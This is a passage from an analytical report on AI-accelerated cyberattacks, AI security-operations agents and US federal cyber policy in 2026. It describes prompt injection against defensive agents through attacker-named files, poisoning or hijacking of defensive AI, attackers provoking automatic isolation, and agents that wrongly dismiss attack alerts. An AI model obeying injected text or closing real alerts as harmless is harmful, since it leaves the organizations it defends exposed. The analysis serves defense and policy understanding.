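The air-traffic failure had a different cause. On November 13, a contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router at a remote site in Arkansas to replace an old copper line with fiber. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) summarizes the December 1 testimony of Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A technician had failed to install the router on October 21. At the second attempt, the technician went ahead despite difficulties with the settings, unaware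 that the main fiber line had a defect. This sent a flood of traffic through the backup copper line.

Older equipment became unstable when it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The problem spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centers, and the agency stopped departures nationwide until the evening. Airlines canceled more than 18,000 flights over three days. The companies still disagree about the details, and L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. But the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and nobody was installing a security patch. Microsoft blamed a latent bug for its outage. The cause of the bank outages isn't established.

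The FAA case shows why people who run old networks are afraid of changes, though it isn't evidence that fast patching is dangerous. L3Harris had done this kind of replacement thousands of times, according to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, but one bad installation still grounded flights across the country. An administrator who has seen that happen will want to test a patch for longer than three days.

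Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how harmful an outage would be compared with a break-in. As an invented example, suppose an unpatched server has a 1% chance per day of a break-in, and installing the patch untested has a 3% chance of causing an outage. A week of testing adds about a 7% chance of a break-in. Even if testing would catch every problem, patching immediately is better unless an outage would be more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a break-in. An outage wouldn't be that harmful for most company websites, but it easily could be for an air traffic control network.

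AI-assisted attackers raise the daily risk of a break-in, so it is reasonable to accept more failed patches than before. Organizations with several machines that do the same job can also limit the damage from a failed patch by patching a few machines first and the rest some hours later. The systems most likely to cause a national outage often have no spare, so they cannot be patched in stages this way.

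### Removing the target

Florian Roth, the Nextron researcher quoted earlier, thinks organizations should spend less effort trying to patch faster and more on having fewer things to patch, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism," according to Help Net Security. He thinks a company should have a good reason for keeping each open port, plugin, feature, supplier connection and long-lived password, and should withdraw some services altogether. He also thinks obscurity no longer keeps a system safe, because it is now practical for agents to study even small companies closely, down to the history of their code.

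Removing a system protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet and attacks that come before a patch exists, which patching cannot do. A company that had shut down an old PHP site in September would have had nothing to do on October 21. For PHP 7.3 and older, which received no fix, IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that moving off the old version was the only real remedy.

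Removing unused services can also reduce risk by more than their share of the total. If a company has 100 exposed services, the ten that nobody uses may account for a third of the risk, because they are probably also the ten that nobody patches. The attacker who robbed South Korean banks got in through secondary systems for brokers and mobile staff. The Greek government intrusion described earlier began with authentication keys from 2022, the kind of long-lived credential that Roth wants organizations to get rid of.

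Still, many services have to stay online. A bank can't take its customers' login page off the internet, and if a company puts its internal tools behind a VPN, attackers can target the VPN instead. Cisco Talos lists VPN devices among the systems that attackers exploited in its second-quarter cases. Removing servers also does little against phishing, because employees still need email. Roth wants organizations to remove servers in addition to covering the basics, including phishing-resistant logins, faster patching and offline backups.

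Removing old services also meets resistance inside organizations, because each one usually has a few users who will complain, while the security team gets no credit for preventing an attack. A company with no list of its exposed machines can't begin to make the case for removing them. BOD 26-04 therefore requires agencies to keep identifying and labeling every machine that outsiders can reach, which may be more useful than the three-day deadline.

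## Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

So far AI has helped well-funded defenders a lot and small ones much less. It can cut several minutes from the time it takes to investigate an alarm, but many organizations still require a person to approve any shutdown, and an intruder may finish the attack while they wait. Letting AI act without approval would save that time but create risks that attackers don't face.

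### What AI does with an alarm

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for intruders. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. Most alerts are harmless, but somebody has to check each one before closing it.

AI can sort alerts, gather evidence on each, recommend a response and, if the organization allows it, carry out that response. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent they built for a university's security center. One real alert reported that an address on the university's network had contacted a server associated with malware. The agent confirmed the connection in the network logs and found that 17 of 95 security scanners flagged the server's domain name. It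 then traced the address to a Windows computer and its owner, and recommended isolating the computer and blocking the domain. Each step was simple, but a person would have had to search five different systems one after another.

Containment can mean isolating a machine by cutting its network connections, so that the intruder can't control it or use it to reach other machines. It can also mean ending an account's sessions and blocking new logins.

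### Trials with human analysts

The university agent reduced the total time for eight real alerts from 105 minutes to 68. But the researchers handled every alert twice, once with the agent and once without, and the second attempt was easier because they already knew the case. On first attempts alone, they averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, about 37% less. Each average covers only four alerts, and the researchers had built the agent themselves.

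A larger study tested analysts on two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Virtualization Review (2025) reports that analysts using a product from Dropzone AI finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. Their accuracy was 97% on the first alert, compared with 86% for analysts without the product, and 85% compared with 81% on the second. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* says the study had 148 participants and was Dropzone's own, so these are best read as a vendor's figures.

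Microsoft ran a randomized trial of its own product, an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each reviewed 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it flagged as malicious came first in their queue. The analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work.

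That figure assumes that analysts skip everything the agent has cleared, and it comes from a set of emails on which the agent made no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain was 3.1 times. In both cases about 83% of the gain came from giving analysts fewer emails to read, rather than from the agent's explanations.

Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would notice. When the agent cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without AI. Bono concludes that having people recheck cleared emails is mostly a waste of their time. That may be right, but the result also means human review is a weak safeguard against an attacker who has learned to get past the agent.

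### When AI closes the case by itself

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that decide alone whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a person. Each agent received 1,247 of the alerts produced by replaying four days of recorded network activity. An attack in the recording had caused 225 of them.

Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Often an agent searched for related activity, found nothing, and treated that as evidence that the alert was harmless, though it may have searched for the wrong thing. Telling an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

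Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent makes a decision, a second tries to refute it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, close to the ideal of 18%, the share that came from the attack.

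The test was easier than it looks, however. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary agents dismiss alerts too easily, but weaker evidence that the new design is ready for a real network.

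### Permission takes longer than analysis

*CORTEX* (2025) cites a 2025 figure from IBM, which sells security services, showing that organizations took 241 days to identify and contain a breach. If most of that time passes before anyone notices the intruder, an AI agent that reads the neglected half of the alerts could save months.

It would save much less in a fast attack. In Florian Roth's example, an alert arrives in seconds but permission to take a production system offline takes an hour. If an analyst needs 16 minutes to investigate, the response begins after 76 minutes. An agent that cuts the investigation to 10 minutes shortens the total by 8%, to 70 minutes. Criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move to other machines, so both responses are too late. If managers had approved the isolation in advance, it could happen after 10 minutes.

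Part of the hour may go to finding out who depends on the system, because the person on duty may not know and the manager who does may be asleep. Several attacks at once make the wait longer. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft briefing, as quoted by Help Net Security, describes response teams that were built to handle one incident and now face attacks at several sites at once. It recommends that business leaders decide which of these decisions agents may make.

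### Should the defense act without asking?

Booz Allen, which sells cyber defense, recommends approving some actions in advance. According to ExecutiveBiz's summary of its report, isolating compromised systems, blocking malicious traffic and revoking suspicious access should happen automatically within set limits.

Whether this is wise depends on the machine. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the harm that isolation prevents if it is, and C the harm that isolation causes if it isn't. Isolating the machine at once is better than leaving it alone when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

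p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $100 in lost work, and isolating one that has an intruder on it saves $20,000. Automatic isolation then saves money on balance if at least 0.5% of alarms are real. The detection system in the earlier login example, where about 1% of alarms are real, would be good enough. For a hospital's lab system, wrongly cutting the connection might do half as much harm as the intrusion it is meant to prevent, because doctors would be waiting for results. At least a third of alarms would then have to be real, and the same detection system would be far too unreliable.

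A person who checks first can raise p, but B shrinks while they check. Organizations can also reduce C by choosing a milder action. For example, the defense could block the lab system's internet connections but keep its connections to the wards, or suspend one administrator's account for 30 minutes unless somebody extends the suspension. At a water utility, it could cut off remote logins while leaving operators' screens connected to the pumps. These measures won't stop every intruder, but staff can reverse them quickly.

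Attackers can also set off the defense on purpose. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares this to an autoimmune disease. An attacker who can't break into a hospital's pharmacy server might still be able to make it look infected, so that the hospital's defense takes it offline. The same trick could lock the security staff out of their accounts just as the real attack begins.

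The formula favors automatic isolation too much in such cases, because an attacker who can create false alarms controls p. Capping the number of machines the defense may isolate without human approval would contain the damage, though a large real attack might also reach the cap.

A defensive AI agent also reads text that attackers can write. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in such text change what an agent does. An intruder might name a file so that it reads like a note from the IT department about an approved test. A person could fall for this too, but the same agent may guard thousands of companies, so a trick that works at one company might work at all of them.

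Widely used defenses can fail together even without an attacker. Withers mentions the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disrupted many systems at once. Intelligence agencies have a similar worry about their shared classified network, which connects about 600 organizations. The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer wants clear limits on autonomous systems there because one system's actions could affect every connected network, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*.

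### Satellites can't wait for permission

Waiting for people may be hardest in space, which is where the Defense Department official at CyberSat wanted autonomous defenses, as Waterman reported.

Satellites now send their data to the ground for analysis, which takes time, according to The Aerospace Corporation, a research center that works for the US government. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one ground station for only about ten minutes per pass, and in a war the enemy might also jam the link, so permission from the ground could arrive very late or never.

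Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit* describes an early test in which the consulting firm Deloitte launched a small satellite carrying an intrusion detector and began attacking the satellite. In one attack, malicious software impersonated another part of the satellite, which is possible because most satellites' components accept any message as genuine. Deloitte says the detector detected all of the first six attacks. But these were the simplest of 20 planned attacks, Deloitte had designed both the attacks and the detector, and the detector could only alert people on the ground.

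Deloitte says that future versions of the detector might respond on their own, for example by switching off an instrument or putting the satellite into safe mode. The tested version can receive data from the satellite but can't send anything back, so an attacker who took it over couldn't use it to control the satellite. A version that responds would need to send commands to the satellite, so it would lose that protection.

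Safe mode is also a questionable defense in a battle. A satellite in safe mode shuts down everything it doesn't need to survive and waits for instructions, which may be what the enemy wants. It would be better to automate ignoring commands from the one suspicious component, if the satellite can work without that component.

In June 2026, Brian Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, said AI would have to make some defensive decisions on the spot. He thinks it could eventually do 75% to 80% of routine defensive work. But he said the Defense Department couldn't yet let AI decide independently at scale, partly because adversaries might poison or hijack it, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work*. Hermann wants people to approve each response rule AI proposes at first, and to let some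 rules take effect immediately once they trust the system.

### Why attackers might gain more

Scholars call the relative advantage of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance, a term with several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) mentions the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack, among others, and argues that asking how AI shifts the balance is more useful than asking which side is ahead. Withers mostly uses the term for the resources each side needs to succeed.

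Attackers traditionally have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Withers thought in September 2025 that AI had so far offset some of this advantage, because automated defenses cost little to run across a whole network. He worried that rising computing costs, fully automated attacks and unreliable AI could undo that gain.

The best models do better when they run longer, so a thorough search for flaws is expensive. Suppose a hospital group has 500 different systems and a thorough AI examination of each costs $2,000. The group would have to spend $1 million to check them all, while an attacker could examine ten for $20,000. If 4% of the systems have a serious hidden flaw, the attacker would have a 34% chance of finding at least one.

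But defenders who use the same software can share the cost. OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on its October search of the Linux kernel, and the resulting fixes can protect everyone who installs them. The cost argument is weak for widely used products like this, but stronger for things only one organization has, such as custom web applications and network settings.

Computing costs don't seem to have decided the outcome of the known AI-run attacks. Most ARTEX users ran cheap DeepSeek models, and many of the weaknesses they found were ordinary. A defender could afford to run a similar agent on its own network first. Computing costs would matter more against a well-funded spy agency that spends heavily on one target.

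The warning about automation has held up well. Withers still considered an AI that could carry out a whole attack speculative, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 could usually take over AISI's simulated corporate network. In real campaigns, people still choose the targets.

The evidence since then supports the reliability argument best. If an attacker's agent fails, the attacker can usually try again or choose another victim. GTG-1002's agent invented passwords, but the group still got into four organizations. A defender whose agent dismisses 40% of attack alerts or shuts down the wrong server has a much bigger problem.

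Even a modest lead for attackers could have a large effect. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models an organization's open vulnerabilities as a queue that grows as new ones arrive and shrinks as defenders fix them. In the simplest queue of this kind, with random arrivals and repair times, the average number of open flaws is

λ / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of flaws arriving per day and μ the number the team can fix. If four arrive and the team can fix five, an average of four are open. If AI quadruples both numbers, the average is still four, and each flaw stays open for a quarter as long. But if only arrivals rise, by 20% to 4.8 a day, the average jumps to 24. Above five a day, the backlog grows without limit. The paper's own example also shows a disproportionate increase when only attackers use AI.

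### What defenders have that attackers don't

Defenders can see their own source code, settings and logs, while attackers usually start outside the system. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. In 23 matches, two teams of AI agents each defended a machine while attacking the other team's identical one. The defending agents had full administrator access, and the attacking agents got only the target machine's address.

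| What counted as success | Share of 46 team attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Attack: getting into the other machine | 28.3% |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: fixing a flaw and keeping the service running | 23.9% |
| Defense: also keeping the attacker out entirely | 15.2% |

Defenders were ahead only when repairs counted even if they broke the service. On the two stricter measures, the difference between defenders and attackers could easily be chance. Hospitals and utilities have to meet the stricter standard every day. The matches lasted 15 minutes and used a model from May 2025, so the percentages are out of date, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software.

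Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaws, which may be their best long-term advantage. Rewriting a program in a language such as Rust prevents most memory errors, and hardware keys defeat fake login pages. Even a much better attacking model then has few flaws of that kind left to find. AI reduces the work of rewriting programs, though somebody still has to test the new program and replace the old one.

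Another advantage is early access to the strongest models. Withers suggested releasing them in phases, so that defenders of critical software could find and fix flaws before everyone else gets the same tool. This head start matters because tools that find vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, give an idea of how large that head start was in July 2026 (summarized in Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Kimi K3 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. On AISI's corporate network, however, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Restricting the strongest models therefore gave defenders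 a clear lead in writing difficult exploits, but it couldn't keep attackers from getting a model that sometimes takes over a weakly defended network.

A head start also doesn't guarantee that defenders find every flaw first. Withers asked whether stronger models catch all the flaws that weaker ones do. Claude Mythos 5.2 failed to rediscover about a tenth of the published vulnerabilities in its test, so even a very strong model can miss flaws that others have found.

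Defenders can also lose access to the AI models they rely on. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The shutdown would not have affected an attacker running a downloaded model, but a hospital abroad that relied on the disabled models for its defense would have needed a substitute the same day.

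### Small hospitals and utilities

Much of this theory assumes that defenders bear all the losses from a break-in and can invest to prevent one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many companies meet neither condition. It calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and notes that small organizations, often including infrastructure providers, lack the budget for cyber defense.

If both sides get better AI, a large bank may well gain more than its attackers because it can apply for restricted models, keep analysts on duty all night and switch to a spare system if its defenses isolate the wrong one. A small water utility may have only one technician, who also handles office IT. It will probably fall behind, because its attackers improve whether or not it buys new tools.

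An agent needs complete logs to search, and staff must be available at any hour to respond when it finds an intruder. These needs are bigger obstacles than the price of a model. Tsegai and colleagues' design worked almost as well with a small open model, and the university agent ran on a free model on local hardware.

A small organization could pay an outside company that does this for many customers, which spreads the cost of staff and AI. This arrangement also gives attackers a reason to target that company, as Storm-0940 did with a backup service.

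Automatic containment would be most useful to organizations that have no one available around the clock to approve it, but they are the least likely to know which machines they can safely disconnect. The water utility's technician could find out by going through the plant with an operator and listing what stops working when each computer goes offline. This might take a few days and requires no AI. Without the list, it would be reckless to let an automatic defense isolate anything connected to the pumps.

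## What has the US government changed in response?

The most concrete change is BOD 26-04, which takes effect on December 7, 2026, and cuts the shortest standard deadline for federal patching to three days. The government's other measures are mostly plans or voluntary programs without published results, so it is hard to tell whether they have shortened any other part of the defense cycle. Nearly all of them came before the ONCD warning. Since then, the biggest change at the office has been in its leadership.

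### The March 2026 cyber strategy

On March 6, 2026, the White House released "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America." It is seven pages long, while the 2018 and 2023 strategies were about 40 pages each, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026).

Part of it fits the later warning well. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, quotes its promise to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems." A defender who can do that doesn't have to wait for a first victim. One way is to take over attackers' servers. The administration says it has seized Chinese state-sponsored hacking platforms and allowed vetted American companies to go after foreign cybercriminals, according to the list of achievements in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director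 Selected* (2026). Such operations can stop a campaign before the defense cycle begins, but a gang that loses one server can usually rent another.

The strategy also promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending networks, as quoted by Cyber Daily. Agentic AI could speed up detection and analysis, but Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, described the strategy as a statement of intent, with action items to come.

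In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren criticizes the strategy for favoring offense and for not naming China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. He also objects that it promotes AI as a defensive tool but doesn't address attackers' use of AI to speed up and expand their campaigns, which is almost exactly what the ONCD official warned about eight months later.

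### AI tools in federal agencies

Five days after the strategy came out, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, brought agency security chiefs and technology companies together to discuss AI tools for detecting, investigating and responding to intrusions. Many agencies already used commercial security products with some AI in them, and some were adding AI to tools they had built themselves, according to OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

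Most of the obstacles were old. Agencies varied in how well they knew what machines they had and controlled logins, which limited what AI could do for them. Security data were also spread across separately run networks, so the participants concluded that AI tools would have to work where the data already were.

Before running new software, an agency also has to grant it an authorization to operate, a formal approval of its security. The participants wanted a continuous version of this process, along with faster purchasing. This may be the most useful idea from the meeting, because an agency gets no benefit from a tool it is still waiting to install. OMB published no figures on how many agencies use AI tools or how much time the tools save, so there is no good way to tell whether federal detection has become faster.

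### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). These are its main tasks for civilian defense:

| Task | Who leads it | Due | What it could speed up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue new directives and widen access to AI security tools | CISA | July 2 | Patching and detection |
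| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 | Finding flaws and distributing patches |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB | July 2 | Finding flaws |
| Test models' cyber abilities and arrange early government access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | August 1 | Finding flaws before attackers have the same model |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Any step that is short of staff |

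CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days after the order, well before the deadline. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which may deter some criminals but is unlikely to deter foreign intelligence services.

The model testing has two stages. First, the agencies develop classified tests of cyber abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models meet it. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The government and the developer can select those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure also get the model early.

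This gives defenders the kind of head start that Withers suggested, but 30 days is little time to fix the flaws as well. In Verizon's data, organizations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a known exploited flaw, so many would still be patching after 30 days even if the government found every flaw on the first day and patches were available immediately. The partners' early access would add some time.

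Participation is voluntary, and the order bars the use of these provisions to require licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The administration had not yet made the framework public in mid-July, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

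Accounts differ on whether Trump weakened the order before signing it. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Mark Warner called it a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the deadline for creating the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). But David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the government's review period for new models had also shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22, so any major weakening probably happened before then.

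### What has the clearinghouse done?

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days late. A senior official told reporters that it would keep organizations from duplicating each other's vulnerability scans and fixes, and that government and industry engineers would check, rank and fix the flaws.

A clearinghouse could help volunteer maintainers who are overwhelmed by AI-written flaw reports. If forty of a maintainer's fifty new reports duplicate other reports, the clearinghouse could remove them and test the remaining ten, so the maintainer could start on the patches days earlier. It could also tell operators which patches to install first.

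However, Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix flaws. At the launch, the administration didn't name the participating companies. It also didn't say which agency would run daily operations, how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protecting the data is important because a list of serious, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

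In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That expectation seems fair. The White House's November list of achievements includes "creating a clearinghouse to find and patch vulnerabilities," but the administration doesn't appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many patches it has helped distribute.

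The PHP2Shell flaws would have been a good test of Gold Eagle. Two companies found them independently about a month after its launch, the kind of duplication it is meant to prevent. It is unclear whether either company reported them to the clearinghouse. Even if both did, tens of millions of PHP services were still running unfixed versions a week after the patch, and Gold Eagle had no power to make their owners update.

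Funding may be another constraint. The order relies on existing funds, and Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Who can make agencies act?

ONCD has a duty to coordinate the government's response but little power to compel anyone. Executive Order 14409, for example, mentions the national cyber director in five places, always as someone for other officials to consult or coordinate with, and gives the director no task to lead.

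In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, a Lawfare article published on the day of the signing, Frazier (2026) argues that this weakness comes partly from the office's design. Congress gave the director many responsibilities but few powers that don't already belong to the president, so a director's influence depends on being close to the president and trusted by him. ONCD also has only 85 full-time employees, and the president's budget would keep that number while cutting the office's funding by $3 million.

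In Frazier's account, Bessent reportedly pushed for the order because he worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Trump then called off a planned signing at the last minute, reportedly after Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating and that the order could slow American innovation. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew about the cancellation in advance. Trump had signed the order by the time Frazier's article appeared. The article treats the order as shelved, but this doesn't affect its account of who made the decisions.

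He wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" within the president's office for national cyber strategy, as it did for the US trade representative in trade policy, and to have the director lead the response to new cyber risks. Congress could also let the director's office check agencies' regulations for conflicts and oversee cyber spending across the government. The office can currently review an agency's cyber budget but can't move the money.

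These changes might prevent some disputes between departments. They would do less for the defense cycle itself, because CISA can already order civilian agencies to patch, and neither office can order most private companies to do so. A title also doesn't guarantee influence with the president. Ferren thought in March that ONCD had gained authority under Trump, but three months later Bessent was reportedly shaping AI policy more than ONCD's director was.

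ONCD has nevertheless launched two small programs of its own. One offers security resources to water utilities in Texas, and the other is a six-month pilot in South Carolina that helps rural hospitals strengthen their networks and replace aging equipment, according to Otto (2026), in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*. Both are aimed at the organizations least able to defend themselves, and replacing a machine that can no longer get patches is more useful than another alert. But the programs reach only a small part of the country.

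### The change of director

Cairncross left on November 19, about two weeks after the ONCD warning. There is no sign that the two were related.

The first reports described an amicable departure. Isenstadt and Curi's *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said Cairncross didn't want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. But White House officials soon said instead that Trump's new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had pushed him out. ABC News' *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026) quotes a source who said Trump believed Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job." Trump told reporters on November 20 that he hadn't considered Cairncross good enough, according to Mediafax's *Nu era suficient de bun*.

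Trump's statement makes the second account much more likely. But Cairncross had acknowledged his lack of a technical background at his confirmation hearing in 2025, so that alone doesn't explain why he had to leave in November 2026. Miller's arrival is a better explanation, since replacing Cairncross was one of Miller's first tasks, according to the Hindustan Times. The outages that month and the quarrel with Treasury may have added to the pressure. Cairncross reportedly thought the department had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent's side thought he lacked urgency (Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026)).

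The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director. On November 23 it decided that Trump would nominate her for the permanent job instead, and because a nominee can't also serve as acting director, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton took that role, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The White House sent the nomination to the Senate on November 30. As of December 5, Davies is a senior adviser at the Office of the National Cyber Director, awaiting confirmation.

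Davies ran cybersecurity at Unilever and Estée Lauder, experience that Cairncross lacked. Clayton also chairs the administration's commission on AI, so ONCD may have more influence under him, though he has two other demanding jobs. The office has lost people who knew its AI work. Its head of policy left in June and later joined OpenAI, and other senior staff left after the executive order.

### CISA has fewer people for more work

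CISA does much of the practical work in the federal defense cycle. By March 2026 it had lost roughly a third of its workforce, according to Ferren. If the same amount of work were spread evenly among the remaining employees, each would have about 50% more to do.

CISA's workload has grown, however. Google's analysts found that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled between January and October, and BOD 26-04 requires CISA to assess every flaw with a CVE number. If the team doing this work lost a third of its analysts while the number of incoming flaws doubled, each analyst would have three times as many to assess. CISA may have spared that team from cuts, and AI can do part of the assessment, but the agency would need a large gain in productivity to keep pace. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* observed that the administration had offered no detailed plan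 for how CISA would meet its duties under the strategy with its limited capacity.

CISA also has no Senate-confirmed director. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, oversees information security at the software company Palantir. At his hearing on November 19, senators questioned him about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff. He said he would look for gaps and ask for more resources if necessary.

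His nomination is in trouble for other reasons. He refused to say who won the 2020 presidential election and denied that the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol was an attack. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, each said they would block him from any group of nominees that the Senate approves together before January. The Senate could still vote on him separately, but that takes time it may prefer to spend on other business.

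### The argument over regulation

The administration opposes heavier regulation mostly because it could slow AI development. Cairncross argued that security measures shouldn't slow the development of AI, which defenders also need. Sacks praised the 30-day review because companies could run it alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. Bessent called the order a good balance between innovation and safety.

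The administration argues that security rules are costly for companies that run infrastructure. The 2023 strategy favored mandatory security standards for critical infrastructure, while the 2026 strategy avoids new rules and aims to streamline existing ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). Some companies do face overlapping or contradictory requirements, as Ferren acknowledges, and the paperwork takes time that engineers could spend installing patches.

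Ferren objects that companies are unlikely to spend the savings on security. Customers, suppliers and the public bear much of the cost of a breach, so a company can save money by protecting itself too little. He is probably right, since years of voluntary advice have left many known flaws unpatched. The administration also makes its own agencies follow CISA's deadlines rather than relying on goodwill. But a similar deadline for a water utility with one technician would achieve little without money for more staff or new equipment.

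As Pentagon CIO, Kirsten Davies suspended a requirement, due to take effect on November 10, for outside assessments of defense contractors' security, and began a review of the program (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*). This saves contractors some money, but the Pentagon will have to rely more on what they report about their own security at a time when AI-run attacks are targeting the defense industry.

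The administration has intervened with AI companies more than its order suggests. It used export controls against Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Gold reports that this seemingly haphazard approach led many in the industry to ask for more consistent regulation. A company might well prefer a predictable 30-day test to a sudden order that takes its product offline.

### Proposals before Congress

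According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain AI models before their release, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act outlines security testing for the most advanced models. Neither bill would help agencies install patches sooner. Renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expires on December 11, would affect cyber defense more directly because companies could keep sharing threat indicators without new legal doubts.

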